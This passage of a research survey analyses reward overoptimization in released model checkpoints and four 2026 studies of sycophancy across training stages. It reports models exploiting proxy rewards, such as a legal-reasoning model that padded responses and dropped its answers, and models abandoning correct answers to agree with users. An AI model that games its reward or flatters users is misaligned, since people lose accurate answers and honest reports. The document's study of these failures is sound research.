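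Real training also changes a model in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes raise KL without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. In the worked example, a model that agreed with the false claim every time, and differed in no other way, would be only 1.6 nats from the reference policy. If KL on such prompts is 10 nats, most of it must come from something other than the rate of agreement.

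The KL needed to reach a given score also depends on the optimization method. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9 nats by the formula Gao and colleagues use, log n − (n − 1)/n, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach similar scores. They advise against using KL to compare methods. For DPO and its relatives, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that a curve in the square root of KL fits with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. So √KL is a reasonable axis within a DPO run and within a reinforcement learning run, but there is no good reason to plot the two as a single line.

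Model size may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a KL penalty, the Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably at the lower learning rate while their KL grew steadily. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a similar KL but overoptimized severely, and none of its variants beat the SFT model, even at half that learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the KL a model can reach without overoptimizing depends on the model.

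Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both their model sizes, but they varied only the language model and kept the reward model fixed. In the standard recipe that Çağatan and Akgün describe, the reward model starts from the SFT model, so changing the model size probably changed the reward model too. Çağatan and Akgün also ran each configuration only once, and it is odd that the middle size was the one that failed. They acknowledge that chance could explain some of this. Their runs are a good reason not to assume that equal KL means equal pressure in two models, but they don't show how to convert one model's KL into another's.

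The amount of preference data gives a clearer reason for caution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* predicts that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Beyond the budget, further KL risks exploiting errors in the proxy, so 8 nats could be safe for one model and excessive for another with less data. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training one. The absolute budget also depends on how well comparisons for one prompt generalize to others, which nobody has measured for the released families.

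For released models, calculating the pressure from the developer's published KL penalty gives unrealistic values, even though λ is one divided by the penalty's coefficient. OLMo 2 13B's first reinforcement learning run used a coefficient of 0.1 and, under the Tülu 3 scheme, gave 10 points for a correct answer. With these settings, the ideal policy would multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^100 relative to wrong answers, leaving almost no wrong answers on problems the model had any real chance of solving. The actual model still gets many problems wrong because the run ended long before the penalty could balance the reward. The length of the run limited the dose far more than the coefficient did.

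The penalty coefficient is more informative when it varies between otherwise similar runs, as in the Tülu 3 team's trials of several penalties. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on the KL reached and not on the penalty, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, checkpoints from an unpenalized run like Olmo 3's can stand in for runs at different levels of optimization pressure.

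We can still compare two families by whether the trait rises or falls as √KL grows in each, and by the shape of the curve. Ranking them by the trait's level at, say, 5 nats assumes that they share a common scale, which nobody has established.

### Proxy reward gained

Training directly maximizes the proxy score, which makes it a natural measure of dose. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between the two scores and later reached a higher gold score.

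Using this measure requires the original reward. An outsider can largely reconstruct it for Olmo 3, because Ai2 has published the prompts, the checking rules and the instructions to the judge. For a trait like flattery, the total score would be a poor measure of dose, because nearly all of a run's gain could come from mathematics. The rise in the judge's scores on chat prompts would be a better one.

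Scores from different rewards cannot be compared without adjustment. The zero point of a learned reward model is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A checker's score has a fixed meaning but also a ceiling. Once a model solves nearly every training problem, its score can hardly rise, even if its style continues to change.

DPO has no reward model, but in its theory each response has an implied reward equal to a constant times the log of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The average of that log-ratio over the model's own responses is, by definition, the KL from π_ref. A plot of a trait against the implied reward gained during DPO is therefore the KL plot with a rescaled horizontal axis, so agreement between the two adds no evidence.

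## What does reward exploitation look like when it is known to occur?

A test that finds no effect is informative only if it would have detected the effect had it been present. Experimenters check this with a positive control, a case in which they know the effect is present. For reward exploitation, the best controls are training runs in which researchers recorded both the proxy reward and a better measure of quality. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curve came from such runs. Two later sets of runs are closer to the released checkpoints: the Tülu 3 team's reinforcement learning trials and a legal-reasoning experiment with a deliberately bad reward.

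### Weakening the KL penalty in Tülu 3

Before the final Tülu 3 runs, Lambert and colleagues trained an experimental DPO checkpoint on GSM8K, MATH or instruction constraints, one task at a time. They tried KL penalties of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on each task, and went down to 0.001 in further GSM8K trials. A weaker penalty lets the model move further from its starting point, so the sweep amounts to a series of increasing doses.

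The proxy, which was the program's verdict on the training problems, rose on all three tasks, and so did the score on the matching test set. The average over the whole evaluation suite, a better measure of overall quality, did not reliably improve. Runs with weaker penalties drifted further and typically ended with lower averages. In one set of GSM8K trials, the average dropped sharply at high KL.

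In another set of GSM8K trials, which compared the checker's reward alone with a reward that also included a learned reward model's score, the run with the largest KL had the highest average. Higher KL therefore tends to accompany decline, but with at least one clear exception. The checker alone gave better GSM8K results than the combined reward. A learned reward model gives training more errors to exploit, which could explain the difference, but noise in its score could also explain it without any exploitation.

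It is doubtful that the GSM8K runs show exploitation. Test scores rose along with training reward, so the model got better at the intended skill. The lower average may only mean that narrow training weakened other skills. On GSM8K and MATH, a larger KL did not always come with more reward, even on the training problems, so some of the extra movement was unrelated to the proxy.

Instruction constraints are a more convincing case, and Lambert and colleagues chose prompts with constraints for their examples of overoptimized output. A mathematics checker requires the right answer, but a constraint checker doesn't check whether the response meets the rest of the request. If a prompt asks for a travel plan of at least 300 words, any text of that length will pass. In the *Olmo 3* trial that rewarded only constraints, constraint scores rose while AlpacaEval fell, which fits this explanation.

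The Tülu 3 team trained its models on the constraint types in the IFEval benchmark. To measure how much of the skill carried over to other constraints, the team wrote a test with 52 constraints that do not appear in IFEval.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B, new constraints | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| 70B, IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
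| 70B, new constraints | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 |

Every model they tested, including other developers' models, did much worse on the new constraints, and they suspect that models overfit to IFEval. But some of the new constraints are also harder, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, so the gap does not measure exploitation. The change between checkpoints is more informative. Reinforcement learning slightly raised scores on both IFEval and the new constraints, so the released models do not show the decline that the constraint examples illustrate.

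One score did fall in the released 8B model. Its refusal rate on 300 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering harmful requests, went from 88.3% after SFT to 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. Exploitation is a possible cause, since a refusal seldom satisfies a formatting constraint, so training may favour compliance. Nobody has tested this, and the model may instead have forgotten some of its safety training.

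The 70B model's refusal rate barely changed in the last stage, falling from 69.0% to 67.7%. That stage was a very small dose, since KL stayed well below 1 throughout the run, probably because the learning rate was low. So if a trait holds steady between the 70B DPO and final checkpoints, that is weak evidence that the reward does not favour it.

The team's DPO trials show a similar decline. They started with an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 across the benchmarks and trained it using a form of DPO that corrects for response length. After three passes through the data at one learning rate, the average was 55.7 with a KL penalty of 15, 55.2 with 10, 53.4 with 5 and 46.8 with 2. A single pass with a penalty of 5 gave 57.3, above the starting point. More optimization hurt, but the results don't include how much the proxy improved or measurements of any trait, so we can't tell from them what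 the model was doing instead.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (1.0), legal jargon terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each measured relative to the original model's average. Correctness did not affect the reward, but they logged it separately. After 476 steps of GRPO, they tested the model on 320 questions not used in training.

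| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among responses with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from missing answers. The model started at chance, so worse reasoning alone could hardly have lowered its accuracy to 7%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end of the response. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward increased with word count up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Mean length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, so many responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer.

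The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether it did, and they suggest retesting it with a higher limit. The improved accuracy among answered questions does not settle the matter, because it rests on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five.

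They also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal policy under such a reward, but it shows less than that. If a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer, the reward is the same either way, and training does not push the model to leave the answer out. Not answering gets a higher reward only when an answer would make the response shorter or take up space that rewarded words could fill, as it did here because of the token limit.

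Three early checkpoints show the start of the decline, with accuracy and the surface score measured on the 84 questions.

| Step | Correct answers | Accuracy | Surface score | Proxy reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 of 84 | 50.0% | 0.89 | −0.35 | 0.00093 |
| 30 | 37 of 84 | 44.0% | 0.92 | −0.34 | 0.00198 |
| 45 | 28 of 84 | 33.3% | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0.00725 |

The results resemble a textbook dose-response curve, but the evidence for that shape is weak. The five-answer difference between steps 15 and 30 could easily be chance. The loss of 14 by step 45 is a little over twice its standard error, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Small tests can even produce misleading rankings. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a 36-example evaluation whose order changed when it grew to 500 examples. The direction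 is clear from the 320-question comparison, in which 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The shape of the curve in between is unknown, and the experiment is one run with one random seed.

The KL values also look too small for the effect. If they were in nats per response, the √(KL/2) limit would allow accuracy at steps 15 and 45 to differ by at most about 8 points on similar prompts, whereas the measured difference is 17. Sampling error could explain part of the discrepancy, but the values are more likely averages per token. At 136 tokens per response, 0.00725 per token comes to about 1 nat, which is enough to allow a 17-point difference. Anyone who plotted these values next to per-response KL from another study would wrongly conclude that a very small dose had badly damaged the model.

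### Choosing the measures

The surface score in the legal experiment was meant to track how lawyerly a response looks, but it mostly measures length, because an extra citation barely changes it. It is also built from the same three features as the reward, so it was almost certain to rise with the proxy, and that rise adds little evidence. By the end of training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

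Sahoo and Shenk criticize their own metric on these grounds and conclude that a diagnostic should not share its structure with the reward it monitors. Using Qwen3 32B to rate flattery in Olmo 3's responses would raise the same problem, because Qwen3 32B also supplied the chat rewards in Olmo 3's training. A different judge would be better, and human ratings would be better still.

The measure of quality needs as much care, because the score logged during training in the legal experiment could not show the collapse in plain accuracy. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guesses on every question averages zero, as does a model that never answers. In the second half of the run this score averaged 0.03 while the proxy averaged 1.02, which, taken alone, would suggest that quality had merely stayed flat.

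A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward taught the skill if test questions leaked into the model's earlier training data. *Olmo 3* warns that in this case, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can raise the score as much as training with true ones. For the RL-Zero runs, Ai2 removed overlap between the reinforcement learning data and the base model's training data, so those runs give cleaner evidence of what the reward taught.

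### Why rising training curves are not enough

Ai2 publishes both checkpoints and training logs for Olmo 3's 7B Think model. Researchers usually inspect a reinforcement learning run by plotting reward, KL and response length on the training prompts, as Lambert and colleagues do for Tülu 3. A rise in all three may look like a warning, since all three rose in the legal experiment.

A successful run can produce the same reward, KL and length curves. Reward should rise if training works at all, and KL can grow freely in Olmo 3 because there is no KL penalty. Length is harder to interpret in a reasoning model, which may write longer traces because difficult problems take more steps. In the legal experiment, the reward directly favoured longer answers. Olmo 3's answer checkers do not, but its chat judge could score long answers higher, and a length curve averaged over all prompts would not separate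 the effect of that preference from useful reasoning.

All three curves were recorded on the training prompts under the training reward, so none of them measures quality independently. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which would have looked like a success to someone who saw only the reward. To detect exploitation in the 7B Think run, researchers would need to test its step checkpoints on tasks and traits that the logs do not cover.

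### The signature to look for in public checkpoints

Exploitation has three signs as the dose grows: the proxy rises, a better measure levels off or falls, and a trait the designers did not want rises with the proxy. The third sign distinguishes exploitation from the erosion of other skills, which can produce the first two by itself. The legal experiment shows all three. The Tülu 3 trials on GSM8K show a rising proxy and a falling average, but no trait that earned the extra reward.

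Outsiders can check whether the proxy rose by running Tülu 3's answer and constraint checkers on any of its checkpoints, including on new prompts of the same kind. They can also measure a trait at every checkpoint with any instrument they choose. A better measure takes more work, because the developer has often used the obvious benchmarks to choose the checkpoint, as Ai2 did with MATH and IFEval for the final 8B model. Ai2 kept a second set of tests out of development, which makes them more trustworthy for this purpose, but that set includes no safety test.

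High doses are mostly missing from released checkpoints. Ai2's released stage series does not include the Tülu 3 runs with weak penalties, and no developer would release a model that had stopped answering questions. A released series is more likely to show a trait growing while overall quality still improves.

The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. In the legal experiment, accuracy had already fallen by a third at step 45, within the first tenth of training, so a few early checkpoints were enough to show the decline in progress. The starting and final models alone would show only that accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

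## Does sycophancy grow from one training stage to the next?

Four studies from 2026 measured sycophancy at successive official checkpoints, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Blank and colleagues trace it to preference tuning in Olmo 3, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute most of it to pretraining and SFT. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) argue that the word covers two behaviours, one already present in base models and one that post-training adds. Huang and Cai (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026) find that models usually yield to users before post-training, which then strengthens the tendency in some models and weakens it in others. The studies measure different things and question base models in different ways, which explains much but not all of the conflict.

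### Giving up a correct answer

Blank and colleagues ask a model multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects. After a correct answer, the user objects with one of 11 messages of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The score is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones, averaged over the 11 messages. At the DPO stage, Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score rises from 12% to 32%, while Tülu 3 8B's falls slightly.

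Yang and colleagues use three existing benchmarks, of which SycEval is the closest to this test. It has 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, each with eight rebuttals that name a specific wrong answer. The rebuttals range from a plain contradiction to an invented journal citation. Half follow the model's answer, and the other half come before the question in a fresh conversation. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Olmo 3 7B's SycEval score rises from 60.5% to 63.8% at DPO, while Tülu 3 8B's falls from 50.9% to 45.1%.

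Yao and colleagues also test a bare objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Tülu 3 8B gives up correct answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO. OLMo 2 7B gives them up more often after each stage than after the one before.

The three studies therefore agree on the direction of the change at DPO but not on its size. Sycophancy falls for Tülu 3 8B in all three, rises for Olmo 3 in the two that include it, and rises for OLMo 2 in the one that tests it. For the same two Olmo 3 checkpoints, the SFT model's score is 38% of the DPO model's in Blank and colleagues' test and 95% in SycEval.

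The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered all of Blank and colleagues' questions correctly, so a 7B model probably answers most of them with high confidence. SycEval's rebuttals are also more persuasive, since they offer an alternative and often a reason. When a test already changes the SFT model's answer on 60% of attempts, a later stage has less room to raise that rate.

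### Agreeing with opinions and comforting the user

The other two benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' study have no correct answers. In one, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user. The other, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice and posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judges whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

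| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
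| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

(All values are percentages. SmolLM3's final model is a merge of its preference-tuned model with an earlier one, so its last column doesn't reflect further training.)

Yang and colleagues' figure of 92% is the lowest ratio of SFT score to preference-tuned score in any row. They conclude that preference tuning plays a secondary role because it raises the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average.

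However, three of the four increases come from Olmo 3, where sycophancy rises at DPO on all three benchmarks. It rises on one benchmark for Tülu 3 and on none for SmolLM3. The count is therefore better evidence of differences between recipes than of a general effect of preference tuning. The Olmo 3 results agree with those of Blank and colleagues.

The 92% figure also depends on which score counts as no sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the user's views would score 50% on the opinion benchmark. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint has 83% of its DPO checkpoint's score instead of 92%. That is still most of the score, but the 7.2 points added by DPO no longer look negligible.

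The social score doesn't show that some measures moved in opposite directions. On the forum posts, DPO made Olmo 3 validate users more often (74.0% to 87.6%) and give direct guidance less often, but it accepted the poster's framing much less often (87.7% to 70.5%). The score in the table averages four of the benchmark's seven measures of open-ended replies and leaves out framing on the forum posts. Averaging all seven cuts Olmo 3's rise at DPO from 4.0 points to 1.2 and turns Tülu 3's fall of 0.8 into a rise of 1.5, which would make the count five of nine.

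Tülu 3 is the clearest example of why a single sycophancy score is inadequate. At the DPO stage, it abandons correct answers less often but agrees with opinions more often. A reward that simply favoured agreement should have increased both behaviours, unless it also rewarded correct answers strongly enough to outweigh agreement on factual questions.

### The rise during reinforcement learning

The largest increase after SFT in the table comes from reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's opinion score rises from 81.8 after DPO to 93.5 in the final model, which is more than half of its total rise from the base model. The share of clear answers that go against the user therefore falls from 18.2% to 6.5%. Yang and colleagues report this rise in their results, but their main conclusion compares preference tuning only with the stages before it, so it doesn't cover this later rise.

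Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, because each checkpoint answered every question three times. The score excludes unclear answers, but their number varied only slightly between checkpoints, so a change in how often the model takes a side cannot explain much of the rise either.

Reward exploitation is a plausible explanation. The judge that scores Olmo 3's chat responses may prefer replies that match the user's stated view. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning had no judge, and its opinion score rose by only 1.5 points. But Tülu 3 was already at 92.0 and had little room to rise, which weakens the comparison. Olmo 3's training also rewarded following instructions and constraints, which could make a model follow everything in the prompt more closely, including a biography. Comparing stages cannot separate these explanations.

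The rise also appears only in some kinds of sycophancy. Over the same stage, Olmo 3 gained 4.1 points on SycEval and lost 1.1 on the social benchmark, and Blank and colleagues found no change in abandoned answers. If the judge did reward sycophancy, it rewarded agreeing with stated opinions far more than giving in or offering comfort.

### Influence and firmness

A model changes its answer when a suggestion is strong enough to overcome its preference for the original one. The rate of changed answers therefore depends on both the suggestion's influence and the strength of that preference. Yao and colleagues separate the two by measuring the model's probabilities for the answer letters before and after a suggestion.

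Let â be the answer the model gives without any suggestion, and x the answer that the suggestion names. Write p₀ for the probabilities without the suggestion and p for those with it. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x),

gap = log p(â) − log p(x),

push = gap₀ − gap.

The initial gap measures firmness, and the push measures how much of that gap the suggestion removes. The model flips when x becomes its top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the initial gap.

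Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer, B, 0.20, a log-probability gap of 1.1. Another model gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.6. If the user says "I think the answer is B" and this shifts both models by 2 toward B, the first model switches to B and the second keeps its answer, although the suggestion influenced them equally.

This matters for comparing checkpoints because post-training makes models favor their top answer much more strongly. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The checkpoints came from five lineages, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, where a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up by roughly two to twenty. In the released models, the median probability of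 the top answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, though they answered only 57 to 71% of the MMLU questions correctly.

A firmer model flips less often even if users influence it just as much. Flip rates could therefore fall across training while the influence of the user's opinion holds steady or grows, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that training had reduced deference. A firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

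The same reasoning makes Blank and colleagues' result more striking, because they held accuracy fixed but not firmness. OLMo 2's answers became firmer at every stage. If Olmo 3's did too, the influence of pushback must have grown enough at DPO to offset the extra firmness and still raise the rate.

### Deference before the answer, capitulation after it

Yao and colleagues place a suggestion either before the question or after the model has answered, as an objection from the user. A model that moves towards the early suggestion shows deference, and one that gives way to the objection shows capitulation.

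Every base model showed deference, and base models already deferred more to some sources than to others. Yao and colleagues checked whether each released model matched its base model on the direction of ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement has more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Across five lineages and four datasets, the two matched in 196 of 200 cases.

Some of this influence comes from merely mentioning an option, not from trust in whoever endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, yet it pushed models towards B by at least half as much as a professor's statement did. In base models, a statement from a professor or the user added only about 1 unit of log-odds beyond this effect. Post-training raised that to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family, which includes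 Tülu 3. Deference begins in pretraining, as Yao and colleagues conclude, but post-training added most of its final strength in three of the five lineages.

Capitulation followed a different pattern. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness and replied to each with the bare objection. Except in Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths, base models gave up no more than 20% of the answers in any fifth, and they gave up almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and 6 to 52% of their firmest. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 already capitulated after SFT, before any preference tuning.

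An objection that named another answer had much more effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception among released models. It gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

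Yao and colleagues write in their conclusion that models give up answers "at a rate unrelated to how firmly they hold it". This is true of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct when the user names an alternative answer. But when the user objected without naming one, every post-trained model gave up fewer of its firm answers than of its weak ones.

SycEval's overall score combines deference and capitulation, because half its rebuttals come before the question and half after the answer. If DPO lowers one and raises the other, the overall score could stay the same.

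### The problem of testing base models in conversation

Whether post-training creates capitulation depends on how often the base model already capitulated, and results differ most on that baseline. Base models haven't learned to take turns in a conversation, so researchers must choose a format that makes them behave as if they had.

| Study | How the base model sees the exchange | What the user adds | Result for base models |
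|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Chat template of the matching released model | A bare objection | At most 20% of correct answers given up, with one exception |
| Yang and colleagues | Plain text ending in "Revised Answer:" when the rebuttal follows the answer | A rebuttal naming a wrong answer | 59 to 78% of correct answers turn incorrect |
| Huang and Cai | Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels | An opposing opinion, compared with a neutral remark | Extra flips on factual claims of 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 39 for Olmo 3 7B |

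The words "Revised Answer" imply that the answer has changed, so a model trained to continue text will tend to give a different one. SycEval also counts any wrong second answer as sycophantic, even if it isn't the one the rebuttal named. A base model that is unreliable at arithmetic may solve a problem once and fail the next time without deferring to the rebuttal. Yang and colleagues have no neutral follow-up to measure how often this happens, so their high base scores, and the apparent fall at SFT, may partly reflect unreliability.

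Yao and colleagues' format has the opposite weakness, because their conversational tests use only the chat template, and a base model might keep its answer because it doesn't treat the next message as an objection. They did compare plain and chat formats for suggestions placed before the question, and found that the format neither created nor removed the effect. Llama 3.1's base model changed almost none of its firm answers when the user objected without naming an alternative, but it switched on about half of all questions, firm or not, when the user named one. A model that mostly copies an answer letter from the preceding text would do the same. Mistral's base model doesn't fit that pattern, since its switches fell to zero on its firmest answers.

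Yao and colleagues left out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. As a result, only one of their two lineages with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3, has a measured starting point for capitulation. Even that starting point is not settled, because they also cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge.

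Base models' results on open-ended tests are also hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues removed incoherent replies from the social benchmark, only 15 to 48% of the base models' replies remained. The filter raised the rate at which Olmo 3's base model validated people asking for advice from 26% to 47%, still far below the 84% at SFT. In another part of the benchmark, models judged whether a forum poster was at fault, using posts where the community had blamed the poster. SmolLM3's base model absolved the poster 0.2% of the time and Olmo 3's 99.7%. Each model gave nearly every post the same label, so neither figure measures sycophancy.

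### Following thirty lineages from early pretraining

Huang and Cai avoid several of these problems by writing the model's first answer themselves. They show the model a short moral account, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, followed by an assistant verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Every checkpoint is tested on the same 240 accounts, each with both verdicts, so changes in accuracy between checkpoints cannot alter the set of questions.

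Their measure of capitulation under a stated opinion is

S = P(flip | opposing opinion) − P(flip | neutral remark),

averaged over the two planted verdicts and over the accounts. The subtraction is important. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Without the subtraction, all of those changes would count as sycophancy.

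From DPO onwards, the released Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched away from the planted verdict more than half the time when the user asked for a final answer without applying any pressure. Blank and colleagues' models defended their own correct answers, so they may not switch in this way, but ruling that out would require a neutral follow-up.

Huang and Cai apply this test to 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In Olmo 3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Deference, which doesn't involve the neutral remark, doubled over the same interval. K2-Horizon yielded to users from its earliest published checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, S stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

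Olmo 3's sycophancy rose sharply while the model was learning only to predict text, with no reward or preference signal to exploit, so a rise in a dose-response test is not enough to show reward exploitation. The early rise also makes Olmo 3's base model a poor example of a model without post-training habits. Llama 3.1 8B started with much less sycophancy, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that it rarely gives in to a bare objection.

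Post-training then moved S in both directions. Across 29 lineages the median change from base to final model was 0.11, up in some and down in others. On the moral accounts, Olmo 3 7B Instruct ended below its base model and Think above it. Huang and Cai repeated the test on 240 factual claims, half true and half false, with these results for S:

| Model | Plain labels: base | Plain labels: final | Chat template: base | Chat template: final |
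|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Olmo 3 7B Instruct thus yields less than its base model on moral questions and more on factual ones. Model size also matters, since the Tülu 3 recipe made the 8B model yield more and the 70B model yield less. Blank and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and the main experiments of Yao and colleagues track training stages only in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to larger ones.

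### Which questions a model yields on

A model's average rate of yielding can stay the same while the questions it yields on change. Huang and Cai call the pattern of yielding across questions an item map. To find out when the released model's map forms, they first predict it from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add that checkpoint's item map to the prediction and measure the fraction of the remaining error this removes. A score of 0 means the earlier map doesn't help, and 1 means it removes all of that error.

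Base models scored close to zero, with a median of 0.03. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint scored 0.92. One model's results were a poor predictor of another's when the two shared a base but went through different post-training. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, which another developer trained from Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model.

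In most lineages, reinforcement learning after DPO barely changed the map of which questions the model yields on, but OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its map during RLVR, when its safety score also fell. Among the RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or DPO, the base model's map under plain labels predicted 0.94 of the mathematics model's but only 0.33 of the instruction-constraint model's. Constraint training thus changed the map much more than mathematics training did, although neither reward is related to agreement.

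Sycophancy can grow during reinforcement learning even if the map stays stable. Huang and Cai predict the final map with a regression that has its own intercept and slope, so if the chance of yielding rose equally on every question, the score wouldn't change. Olmo 3's 11.7-point rise on opinions is therefore compatible with a map that was nearly complete at DPO. The DPO checkpoint unsurprisingly predicts the final map best, since it is the closest to the final model in training. Huang and Cai acknowledge that the scores show at which stage the change happened but not what caused it.

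Auditors would benefit from testing a model's own earlier checkpoints. Huang and Cai used several models to predict which fifth of the questions would make Tülu 3 70B yield most. Its DPO checkpoint was correct 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a model from the same base with different post-training and 20% for random choice.

### What remains in dispute

The studies' results are easiest to reconcile for base models. Every study that tests for it finds that base models defer to claims in the prompt, although the strength of the effect varies. Llama 3.1's base model capitulates little when the user only objects, and much more when the user supplies an alternative. Olmo 3's base model capitulates more than Llama 3.1's in both studies that compare them, probably because of its mid-training data.

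The two studies still disagree about how sycophancy on factual questions changes from base to released model. Huang and Cai find that Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B yield more than their base models, while SycEval shows both yielding less. Huang and Cai subtract the effect of a neutral remark and fix the model's first answer, which makes their figures more credible on this point. But the model might not have given that fixed answer itself, and giving it up is not quite the same as abandoning an answer of its own.

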